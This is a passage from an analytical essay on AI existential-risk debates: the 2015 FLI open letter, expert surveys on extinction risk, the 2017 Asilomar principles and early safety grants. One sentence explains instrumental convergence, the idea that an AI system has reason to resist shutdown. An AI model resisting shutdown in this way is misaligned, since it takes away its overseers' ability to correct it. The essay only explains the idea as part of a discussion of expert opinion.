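| 50% | 5,000 | 50,000 | Both |

At these prices, research is worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk above 0.1%, while a pause is worthwhile only for those who put it above 5%. Supporting research therefore shows only that a person puts the risk above 0.1%. Someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could sign the same letters for years. If somebody then proposes a pause, they will disagree, even though neither has changed their mind.

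Horvitz's remark that a small chance justifies some effort expresses the same calculation in words. Alexander called it "pretty much the same position" as that of the most zealous believers. But Horvitz and the believers made the same request, which is a much weaker claim than saying they held the same position.

Opposing a pause doesn't reliably show that someone thinks the risk is low, either. Someone who puts the risk at 50% may think a pause would remove only 0.5% of it, perhaps because other countries would ignore the pause. The expected gain is then 2,500 units, half the cost, so this person votes against it. Conversely, someone who puts the risk at 1% but thinks a pause would cost only 500 units votes for it. To find out what people believe about the risk, one has to ask them about it directly.

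None of this was tested in 2015, because the leading believers rejected bans on research as firmly as the sceptics did. Prominent calls for a pause came in 2023.

### The charge of Luddism

Some opponents of the 2015 letter thought its organisers would go beyond research. Robert Atkinson was president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that called them Luddites that December. According to Russell and Tegmark, he claimed that the people promoting "beneficial AI" were really "AI detractors", that their opposition to autonomous weapons would harm the field and national security, and that research on long-term safety was unnecessary and might cost AI its funding.

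Russell and Tegmark answered the charge of hostility by saying that the goal was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation". They also pointed out that Atkinson's label would have to cover Bill Gates, Musk and Turing. This was good rhetoric, but a person can invent a technology and still want less of it. Their argument that safety research protects progress was stronger. They cited the stock market "Flash Crash" as an example of a local failure of control, and warned that such failures could reduce public confidence and slow AI down.

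Russell and Tegmark were right about funding. Investment in AI had reached record levels during the debate, and they mentioned the billion dollars behind the newly founded OpenAI. This was a strong answer to Atkinson. But they presented record investment simply as good news, and someone who put the risk at 50% would not have found it reassuring.

Russell and Tegmark were less conciliatory about weapons. Thousands of AI researchers had signed a second open letter that year, against offensive autonomous weapons, and Russell and Tegmark compared the signatories to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons. They noted that those bans had not stopped biology or chemistry from flourishing. Alexander's "no bans" therefore needs a qualification, because the movement's leaders rejected a ban on AI research, but some of them wanted to outlaw one use of AI,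 to the disadvantage of armies and arms makers.

Russell and Tegmark's answer made the research agenda easier to support. It also put the agenda's two best-known advocates on record as not wanting AI to slow down, and anyone who later asked for a slowdown would have to explain that position.

### Etzioni's poll

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who had signed the 2015 letter, used a survey to argue that experts did not share Bostrom's worry. He asked AI researchers only one question, when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni described that timeframe as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few of the researchers saw AI as a threat to humanity.

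Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Etzioni then used his answer as evidence that he wasn't worried. By the same logic, they wrote, people should ignore climate change. They added that Etzioni could just as easily have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

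They were right that a distant danger is still a danger, but they used statistics more loosely. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Only the second outcome was in dispute. In a 2017 post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander separated the figures for the most-cited group, giving 13% for "on balance bad" and 8% for existential catastrophe. They could have cited the 8% figure, which is serious enough by itself.

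In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting a colleague who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work and insisted that scientists should assess claims about risk with data. He did not defend the inference from "more than 25 years" to "no threat".

### The early surveys

Alexander, Etzioni and Dafoe were arguing over numbers from a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median respondent gave such a machine an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075.

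The survey's results depended heavily on who was asked. Besides the most-cited researchers, the respondents included people from a conference on the philosophy of AI and from another on artificial general intelligence, whose attendees were presumably more inclined to think such intelligence possible. Respondents as a whole put the chance of existential catastrophe at 18%, compared with 8% among the most-cited group, so a campaigner and a sceptic could each have cited an accurate figure from the same study.

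Katja Grace, who led the surveys at the research group AI Impacts, used a more ordinary sample. In 2016 she and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences, and 352 (about 22%) responded. Grace explained that the invitation offered payment and mentioned progress in the field so that people's opinions about risk would be less likely to affect whether they responded. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

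Her team also described Russell's argument that an advanced machine will give people exactly what they ask for, not what they want. According to the figures on Slate Star Codex, 70% of respondents thought this problem was at least moderately important, but only 5% placed it among the most important in the field. Most (63%) thought that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems, while about 8% thought it was more valuable.

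The survey results measured the disagreement about urgency that Alexander had conceded two years before. He concluded that many experts accepted the arguments and thought them worth investigating, but that very few saw an emergency. He also disclosed a personal relationship with Grace. To estimate how many respondents should have been alarmed, he multiplied the shares who thought AI might come soon, might improve explosively and might have the wrong goals. That gave 14%, nearly three times the 5% who ranked the problem among the most important. The calculation assumes the three beliefs are independent, which Alexander admitted he couldn't check without the individual answers.

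### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 Grace's team repeated the survey on a much larger scale. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals. They had written to about 20,000, and 15% responded. Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

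- How likely are future AI advances to cause it? The median was 5%.
- How likely is human inability to control future advanced AI to cause it? The median was 10%.
- How likely are future AI advances to cause it within the next 100 years? The median was 5%.

These medians are too high to say that AI researchers dismiss the danger, but they are slightly inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances by any route, yet the people who were asked the narrower question gave the higher median. Similarly, respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but that machines could take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

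Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. Although 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

Because Grace and her colleagues kept many questions the same, they could also compare years:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
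| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Support for safety research rose by 21 percentage points while the median estimate of the chance of disaster did not change. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023. The samples changed between surveys, so small changes mean little. But the pattern fits the worked example, since a request that is easy to agree to can gain supporters for many reasons besides fear. Safety research had more money and standing by 2023, and people may have come to see it as a normal part of the field.

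Slowing down was much less popular. Grace and her colleagues asked respondents what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so slowing down would not let rivals race ahead. Even so, only 35% preferred slower progress, including just 5% who wanted it "much slower". Another 27% chose the current speed and 39% preferred something faster. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress also wanted more safety research, they would make up only half of its supporters.

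Most respondents (55%) attributed other people's concerns over future risks from AI "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research.

### Objections to the questions

Tom Dietterich, the AAAI president who had gone to Puerto Rico in 2015, was one of the 20,000 people invited to take part in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any result from such questions could support alarming conclusions. He wanted a careful analysis of each risk, but the survey's questions were mostly about how much to worry.

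Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, did take part and regretted it. He complained that the questions about extinction included no mechanism for it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that junior researchers, who get less email, were more likely to reply. Other critics pointed to money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that prioritizes AI risk.

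Grace told the magazine that it was important to know whether most AI researchers believed existential risk was a concern, and that there should be at least one survey about it. She gave a longer defence in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in 2025, saying that half of the respondents had answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. She also said that her group had little reason to please funders because funding for this kind of work was easy to find, and that it had spent much of the money on paying people to answer, to reduce bias.

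Dietterich was right that one question, about how good or bad the long-run effects of superhuman machines would be, assumed that such machines will exist. The three questions specifically about extinction didn't assume this, and the answers were much the same. Mitchell's suspicion about junior researchers may be correct, but it wouldn't change the result much, because Grace and her colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the estimates.

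Non-response is harder to dismiss. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, the true share would be about 9%. That assumption is extreme, but Dietterich's case shows that some people decline because of what they think of the questions. Grace acknowledged a few such cases and argued that they were rare. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else, so enthusiasts for AI safety could not have produced that median.

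This last point is convincing on bias, but it rather weakens the case for treating the answers as expert judgement. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about the subject is guessing, whatever their professional standing. Respondents who had thought about it a great deal gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Grace accepted that researchers' predictions are often inconsistent and should be treated as rough estimates. She also discussed an experiment in which people saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, before giving their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower than those given with the usual wording. She doubted that the effect would hold up, since it had appeared only once.

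Her best argument for the survey, which doesn't depend on precision, is that the answers disproved the common assumption that nobody working in AI was worried. Alexander had tried to show the same thing with twelve names, but a sample of thousands was far better evidence. The number can safely support only the claim that most researchers don't rule out extinction, and the headlines about a 5% chance of it went further than that.

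The choice of sample can greatly change the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a small study, surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard using an adapted version of the first extinction question. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The researchers' average was well above their median because a minority gave very high figures. The Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction, so their answers can't be taken as representative of any wider group.

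### Later surveys and the question of slowing down

In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers. Grace put the response rate at 4%. The team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and reported in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk was not the main worry. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted that the researchers answered before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

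This is compatible with the AI Impacts results. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The 2023 respondents had shown a similar order of concern. Of eleven scenarios, the spread of false information worried the most respondents, with 86% expressing substantial or extreme concern. People answering an open question name what comes to mind first, while a question about probability also gets answers from people who might never have raised the subject.

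For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning and received 111 responses, about 10%. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", and 42% that AI that outperforms humans is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both of the first two statements. A researcher can think that the danger deserves attention and that its loudest advocates exaggerate it, and someone with both views would have had no trouble signing FLI's letter.

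Field attributed the scepticism to unfamiliarity. Only 21% of respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to resist shutdown. Those who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated. Alexander had made a similar complaint ten years earlier, that most researchers hadn't understood the arguments.

The evidence for this is thin, though. The correlation was -0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion, and the causation could run the other way, because people who think a worry is silly seldom read up on it. The sample also included safety researchers who were both familiar with the terms and worried, most of whom Field had recruited through an AI safety fellowship. Field gave participants a short text to read, which in some cases argued for concern, and their opinions hardly changed. If ignorance were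 the main obstacle, one would expect reading to help at least a little, although a single excerpt is a weak test.

By 2025 some leading researchers were taking the old idea of an intelligence explosion more seriously. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from the main AI companies and from universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, and the group disagreed about timing and what to do. The interviewees were few and hand-picked, so the study can't show what the field thinks, but it suggests that experts still disagreed about hard takeoff a decade after Alexander identified it as the main point of disagreement.

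The most direct evidence on the expensive request is a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers who answered favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI systems, as Sandle (2026) reported in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress, but the two results are only roughly comparable because the 2023 question concerned AI progress in general and offered a choice of five speeds. If opinion has moved that far, researchers may have raised their estimates of the risk, but a lower estimate of what a pause would cost could also explain the change. In the worked example, someone who puts the risk at 4% opposes a pause that costs 5,000 units and supports the same pause if it costs 3,000.

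## The Asilomar conference and its principles, 2017

In January 2017 FLI held a second, larger conference at Asilomar, in California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safeguards for a new and possibly dangerous technique, so the choice of venue encouraged a flattering comparison. The 2015 letter had recorded support for research, but this time the organisers wanted agreement on how people should develop and use AI. The conference produced 23 principles, including five on what FLI called "longer-term issues".

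### A programme that sceptics could attend

Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists five half-day sessions at the main conference. Friday morning covered AI, economics and law, and Friday afternoon covered automation and jobs. Saturday morning was about creating human-level AI, and the afternoon was about superintelligence. The conference closed on Sunday morning with law, policy and ethics.

Alexander thought this order of topics was deliberate. In his Slate Star Codex post, he compared it to a sandwich, with superintelligence in the middle and lost jobs, autonomous weapons and biased algorithms around it.

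The schedule supports most of this, although two of the five sessions dealt with machines at or above human level, a larger share than the joke implies. The organisers also gave sceptics parts that suited them. LeCun and Etzioni joined Saturday morning's panel on building human-level AI, and Ng joined Friday's on jobs. None of them sat on either superintelligence panel, where the speakers included Musk, Bostrom, Russell and Soares. The three sceptics could hear the case for concern without endorsing or attacking it on stage. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley computer scientist who already worked on making AI compatible with human aims, told Conn in *Anca Dragan Interview* (2017) that the variety of topics was a strength of the meeting.

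FLI held a franker discussion just before the conference, at a workshop for researchers it had funded. One panel debated "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff", the question of urgency that Alexander had identified in 2015. On another, Yudkowsky and four others discussed what could go wrong with artificial general intelligence.

One of the best-received talks at the main conference was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety. The story about the postdoc and the professor who hid the same interest from each other comes from this talk. The audience applauded the call, and other guests talked about the lucrative grants they had won for such work. A nervous young researcher in the hall would have learned that the subject was now respectable and that there was money for it.

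FLI again restricted what guests could repeat, under a rule it called the "FrieNDA", but it posted most of the talks online with the speakers' permission. At least one prominent press report was calmer than the coverage two years earlier, when reporters had turned a letter about research into a warning of a robot uprising. *The AI threat isn't Skynet, it's the death of the middle class* (2017), a forum post about *Wired*'s report from Asilomar, quotes the economist Andrew McAfee's prediction that "people are going to rise up well before the machines do".

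### How FLI drafted the principles

The purpose of the meeting was to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, "should it exist", according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). The drafting had six steps:

1. FLI's team read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, and compiled a long list of views on how to manage it.
2. They reduced the list to a set of principles by looking for overlaps and simplifying.
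3. They surveyed the people who were due to attend, collected corrections and additions, and revised the list heavily.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list. They added principles, improved others, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one.
5. FLI surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle.
6. It kept only what at least 90% of them supported.

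Patrick Lin, a philosopher who studies the ethics of technology, told Conn in *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017) that he had signed the principles because they were "something like a meta-analysis". Stanford, the engineering association IEEE and the White House had each already published guidance, and Lin thought someone needed to consolidate it.

Alexander thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch geniuses debate them over lunch. His own table, moderated by a lucid Harvard philosopher, reached what seemed the obviously correct answers, but his girlfriend reported that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". People don't usually argue that fiercely over platitudes, so some guests probably cared about what a sentence implied and would later be used to support, as well as its literal meaning.

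The guests could add principles as well as delete them, so they had real influence on the text. But FLI wrote the first list and chose who would amend it, so the survey measured agreement among FLI's guests on an agenda that FLI had largely set.

### What a 90% threshold does to wording

Suppose 150 people vote, and each has a limit on how alarming a statement they will accept. Under majority rule, the strongest wording that can pass is roughly what the person with the middle limit will accept. Under a 90% rule, 135 people have to accept it, so the 16th most sceptical person sets the limit. The most alarmed voters could also block a statement for being too weak, but they have less reason to, because they will usually think it true but incomplete.

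The capability caution principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) says that, because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Conn found in *How Smart Can AI Get?* (2017) that everyone interviewed broadly agreed with this, but for reasons that had little in common. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, wanted to prepare for the worst case. Guruduth Banavar of IBM didn't want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be", which is a reason to develop AI further. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed as a scientist, but he disliked the hint that superhuman AI was close, and he worried more about jobs and terrorists than about Skynet.

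Weld was right about the hint, because the principle covers only the assumption that AI will reach a limit. A neutral version would also have covered the opposite assumption.

The principle on risks mentions "catastrophic or existential risks" and requires efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". In Conn's *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017), Weld responded, "How could I disagree?", but was uneasy with the implied premise that the probability was significant. Lin asked what "commensurate" meant, since it could refer to the probability of a disaster, the damage, or the two multiplied together. Lin feared that a large enough loss would outweigh even a tiny probability.

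Lin's example was a catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001%. If it would kill all of the roughly 7.5 billion people then alive, the expected number of deaths is 75. At a probability of 5%, it is 375 million. Two people with these estimates can vote for the same principle even though one wants a small committee and the other an emergency programme.

Soares thought the sentence was too vague and partly wrong. He argued that attention should go where it will do the most good, which isn't always to the largest risk. He proposed a version with "more teeth", in which machines that match or exceed human abilities across many domains pose "enormous global accident risks" if mishandled. Weld balked at even a hint of this, so it is hard to imagine 90% of the guests accepting it.

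The guests agreed that anyone who develops superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and humanity as a whole, not a single country or organisation. The principle leaves open whether anyone should develop it at all, how dangerous it would be, and who decides which ideals are widely shared. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can agree without conceding anything. The head of a company trying to build it can agree too, because such people generally believe they are working for humanity's benefit.

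Some substantive principles still met the threshold. At least 90% supported "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could lead to rapid growth, which is close to Good's intelligence explosion. The principles also use the words "risk", "safety" and "superintelligence", all of which the 2015 letter had avoided. Guests who already worked on catastrophic risk can't account for this level of support. If they made up a quarter of the guests, roughly the share in Puerto Rico, and all voted yes, about 87% of the other guests must have voted yes as well to reach 90% overall. In two years the organisers had considerably widened what well-known researchers would endorse in public, at least among those willing to come.

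Each principle had the support of at least 90% of the guests, but the share who supported all 23 may have been smaller. If each had exactly 90% and the votes were independent, only about 9% of the guests (0.9^23) would have supported the whole list. The real share was surely higher, because someone who likes one of these principles will tend to like the others. At least half of the guests supported all five longer-term principles, since at most 10% rejected each one and so at most 50% rejected at least one.

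*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), a more recent document from the same venue, had no such threshold. More than 100 experts met there in April 2026 to discuss the subject, but the conference's secretariat alone adopted the principles. They are much blunter than those of 2017, stating that AI systems "must not initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons" and that companies' legal and financial obligations should reflect "the overriding priority of preventing extinction risks". The subject partly explains the difference, since the danger of nuclear weapons is already widely accepted. But a small secretariat can also write what it thinks, though it can't then claim that 90% of attendees agree.

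### Whether the agreement existed

Alexander doubted the agreement about alignment research, which aims to give AI systems the goals people intend. He thought the conference had created common knowledge that everyone valued this research, whether or not everyone did.

A conference can create a shared belief that its guests agree, even if they don't. Each guest thinks the others agree and expects them to think so too. Strictly speaking, this isn't shared knowledge, because nobody can know something false. Applause is enough to create the belief, even though people applaud for many reasons, including politeness. The belief can be useful whether or not it is true. The postdoc and the professor only needed to expect that their colleagues wouldn't hold their interest against them, even if those colleagues didn't share it.

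FLI's final survey was better evidence than applause because it asked people about particular sentences, but none of the 23 was the one Alexander had in mind. The closest supports funding for research on AI's "beneficial use", with examples ranging from making systems robust to maintaining people's "resources and purpose" as machines take over their work. Someone could vote for that while thinking mainly of retraining truck drivers, an idea Alexander found very popular among the economists at the conference.

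The 2016 AI Impacts survey provides evidence from outside the conference. Most respondents thought that the alignment problem mattered but that other work was more valuable at the time. A guest at Asilomar would therefore have been about right to conclude that AI researchers generally saw some value in alignment research, but wrong to conclude that researchers considered it urgent.

The organisers were open about the disagreement. FLI published Weld's and Soares's complaints on its own website within weeks. In *Toby Walsh Interview* (2017), Toby Walsh, an Australian professor and early signatory of the 2015 letter, told Conn only that there was "some consensus around some of the interesting questions". Misunderstanding was more likely to come from people reading only the 90% figure and the list of names.

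Later organisers were open about wanting to create common knowledge. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from 2023, lists as an aim creating common knowledge that a growing number of experts took severe risks seriously. Signatures under a sentence about extinction are decent evidence of that.

### The meeting of 1975

*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) compares FLI's conference with its predecessor. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford proposed inserting DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The technique, known as recombinant DNA, worried other scientists, who did not know what might happen if an altered organism escaped. In 1974 a committee under Berg publicly asked researchers to suspend such work. According to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society,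 this was the first attempt at a voluntary moratorium on basic research, and it worked.

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar to set the conditions for resuming the experiments. They agreed on physical and biological containment, such as secure laboratories and weakened organisms. The following year the National Institutes of Health included these conditions in its guidelines for the research it funded. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) names two dissenters, the Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, who warned that regulating risks nobody could yet quantify might bring police into the laboratory.

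FLI's meeting resembled the biologists' meeting in its location and its guest list of experts, but the order of events was reversed. The biologists stopped work first and then negotiated the terms for starting again, while FLI called for a moratorium only six years after its meeting. The biologists lost experiments every month they went without an agreement, so they had a strong reason to settle on something definite. AI researchers had not stopped any work in 2017, so they would have lost nothing if the talks had failed. They also gave up nothing by reaching an agreement.

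The biologists also defined which precautions were "commensurate" with the risk. They graded experiments by estimated risk and matched each grade to a level of containment, so a researcher could find out which precautions an experiment required. No comparable scale existed for AI in 2017, and the 23 principles didn't provide one.

The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) recounts that many participants in the 1975 conference returned to Asilomar 25 years later and agreed that it had worked "only because the organizers had deliberately narrowed the questions". FLI had little room to copy this because its coalition depended on breadth. A meeting devoted solely to containing superintelligent machines would have lost most of the economists and lawyers, and probably LeCun.

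One commenter on Alexander's post questioned the biologists' example, arguing that they had merely delayed useful work, since laboratories now routinely perform the forbidden experiments. Another replied that caution was sensible when so little was known about genes. The first commenter's objection does not apply to FLI's principles, which did not delay any work.

### The public and the companies

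Blue and Hogan think that FLI copied the worst features of the 1975 conference. They argue that the principles promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a leading moral priority, and so drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. They also object that the public could read the results but had no say in the agenda, and that AI companies gained influence over the rules for their own products.

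Blue and Hogan get some facts wrong. They put attendance at "over 1000", but the caption to FLI's group photograph lists just over 150 people, including 16 who missed the picture. The caption omits Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who spoke, but it can't be missing 850 people. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* gives attendance as "more than 100". Blue and Hogan also name Meredith Whittaker among six critics of the industry who were conspicuously absent, but the caption places her in the seated row. Kate Crawford, whose book they cite on AI's environmental damage, spoke on the panel about law.

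These errors barely weaken the argument, because a meeting of 150 people is less representative of humanity than one of 1,000, and the other five critics are not on FLI's list.

The evidence on industry's role is mixed. Three of the seven members of the scientific organising committee worked for Microsoft, Google or IBM, and Google's chief lawyer and Sam Altman of OpenAI were on the panel about law. But Blue and Hogan overstate the case when they claim that the organisers all had financial interests in AI, and the directors of the American Civil Liberties Union and of Human Rights Watch's arms division also spoke. Blue and Hogan are more persuasive about the text itself. They observe that the privacy principle gives people rights over the data "they generate" but not over data that others collect about them, which is the source of much of the money. None of the 23 principles proposes a regulator,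 a penalty or a deadline. Within weeks of the meeting, Hibbard (2017) objected in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that the two transparency principles were "much too narrow", because they covered only harm and judicial decisions.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) defends invitation-only conferences on its *Asilomar AI Principles* page, saying that meetings of experts "can significantly improve common understanding". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, told Gizmodo that the organisers wanted diverse participants but also a process grounded in the knowledge of developers, who understood what was coming. Meeting privately also makes it easier to speak frankly, which was part of its value in Puerto Rico.

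This is a good defence of closed discussion and of the technical principles. Experts know more than the public about whether engineers can verify that a system is secure. They don't know more about how to share the wealth that AI creates or which ideals should guide a superintelligence, and the list covers both. FLI could have kept the private talks and then asked other people about those questions before finalising the text, instead of inviting the public to sign it afterwards.

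Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists from publicly funded institutions should settle such matters with the public early, because it would be "too late" once corporate scientists dominated the research. By Aguirre's account, much of the real progress in AI was already coming from companies such as Google, IBM and Facebook. If Berg was right, it was too late for a conference like the one in 1975. A meeting without the companies would have been more independent, but they could have ignored its decisions.

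### What became of the principles

The principles had more than 1,500 signatures by the end of January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The total eventually reached 5,720, including 1,797 AI or robotics researchers (31%). About twice as many people had signed the 2015 letter. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists far more signatures for the institute's demands for a ban or a halt, with 34,378 for the letter against autonomous weapons and 31,810 for the 2023 pause letter. Anyone could sign, so these totals largely measure publicity. Still, mild wording clearly wasn't necessary to attract large numbers, though it was useful for attracting particular people.

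No one had the job of enforcing or updating the principles. Lin told Gizmodo that norms can work without legal force, and pointed out that the United States had never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but largely complied with it anyway. The comparison is a little generous. Under the race-avoidance principle, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and it is much harder to tell whether a laboratory has cut corners than whether an army has laid mines.

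California's legislators took up the principles in resolutions in 2018 and 2023. The later one, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (California Legislature, 2023), reprints all 23 principles and attributes them to a meeting of "AI researchers, economists, legal scholars, ethicists, and philosophers", without mentioning the executives. As a concurrent resolution, it expresses an opinion and does not bind companies. But it put the phrase "existential risks" into a state legislature's papers, which would have been hard to imagine in 2009.

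In March 2023, FLI used one of the principles as a premise in an argument for pausing AI work. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, quotes the "widely-endorsed" principle that advanced AI could be a profound change in the history of life and that people should manage it with commensurate care, then adds that this "is not happening". Walsh had complained in Conn's *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (2017) that the same principle would fit any society-changing technology, even the steam engine or fire.

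This was a fair use of the text, and it shows the best argument for agreeing on something vague, which is that people who had endorsed commensurate care could at least be asked to show it. But a company could answer that its precautions already matched the risk as it saw it, and there was no agreed scale by which to prove it wrong. Leaders of AI laboratories had backed the principles in 2017, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes, but they did not support the pause letter.

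## What the framing did for funding and academic standing

In mid-2014, MIRI counted fewer than five people working full-time on AI risk as a technical problem. It published the count just before a fundraiser, when a low starting point made the following year look better, but the money available could not have supported a large field. According to GiveWell, MIRI took in $1,237,557 in 2014, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which also studied other threats, had a budget of about $1 million. Timelines lists only two key funders for the years up to 2012, the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn.

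By 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time in the field, and several governments were paying for research. It is harder to establish how much of this growth came from the mainstream framing.

### The first grants

Musk's $10 million gift to FLI paid for a grant competition. FLI published its research priorities alongside the call for proposals, so applicants could choose from the same wide list that had accompanied the open letter. Conn reported nearly 300 applications, and GiveWell noted that applicants requested almost $100 million in total. On 1 July 2015 FLI announced that 37 teams, roughly one in eight applicants, would share about $7 million.

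Some of that money came from a second donor, Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 to pay for more projects and make room for shorter ones. FLI had planned to spend $6 million of Musk's gift on this round, at a fixed $2 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy explained that this schedule made it almost impossible to use the whole sum if any winner wanted to finish in one or two years.

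The winners' subjects were as varied as those in the priorities document. Three teams worked on systems that learn what people want by watching them. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University proposed to make AI systems explain their decisions, Michael Webb of Stanford studied AI's economic effects, and Heather Roff studied how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". Of the projects FLI highlighted, only a MIRI project on human values mentioned superintelligent systems. Tom Dietterich, who later turned down the 2023 survey, also won a grant, so FLI's money evidently reached people who did not share its founders' fears.

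According to MIRI, Bostrom received $1.5 million for a new research centre and MIRI received $300,000. Together, these awards made up about a quarter of the grant round. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the final panel meeting, thought the judges had based their decisions on quality and had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or the existing safety organisations.

The other projects averaged roughly $150,000, which is not much for a university laboratory. FLI had told finalists that bids below $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected this advice had driven away some strong applicants from leading institutions. It also noticed that deep learning, the neural-network method behind most recent progress in AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

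Open Philanthropy was using this money partly to pay for academic standing, as well as for research results. It described the competition as the first to seek mainstream academic work on the subject, and it worried that talented applicants who were rejected would lose interest in the field. It also saw some risk that attention to the field would lead to counterproductive regulation. GiveWell guessed that technical research would have the opposite effect, because people would see less need for regulation if computer scientists seemed to be dealing with the problem. It also thought calls for regulation were premature. One of the field's most important donors therefore expected academic respectability to reduce the demand for regulation, and did not see this as a drawback.

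### Larger donors and governments

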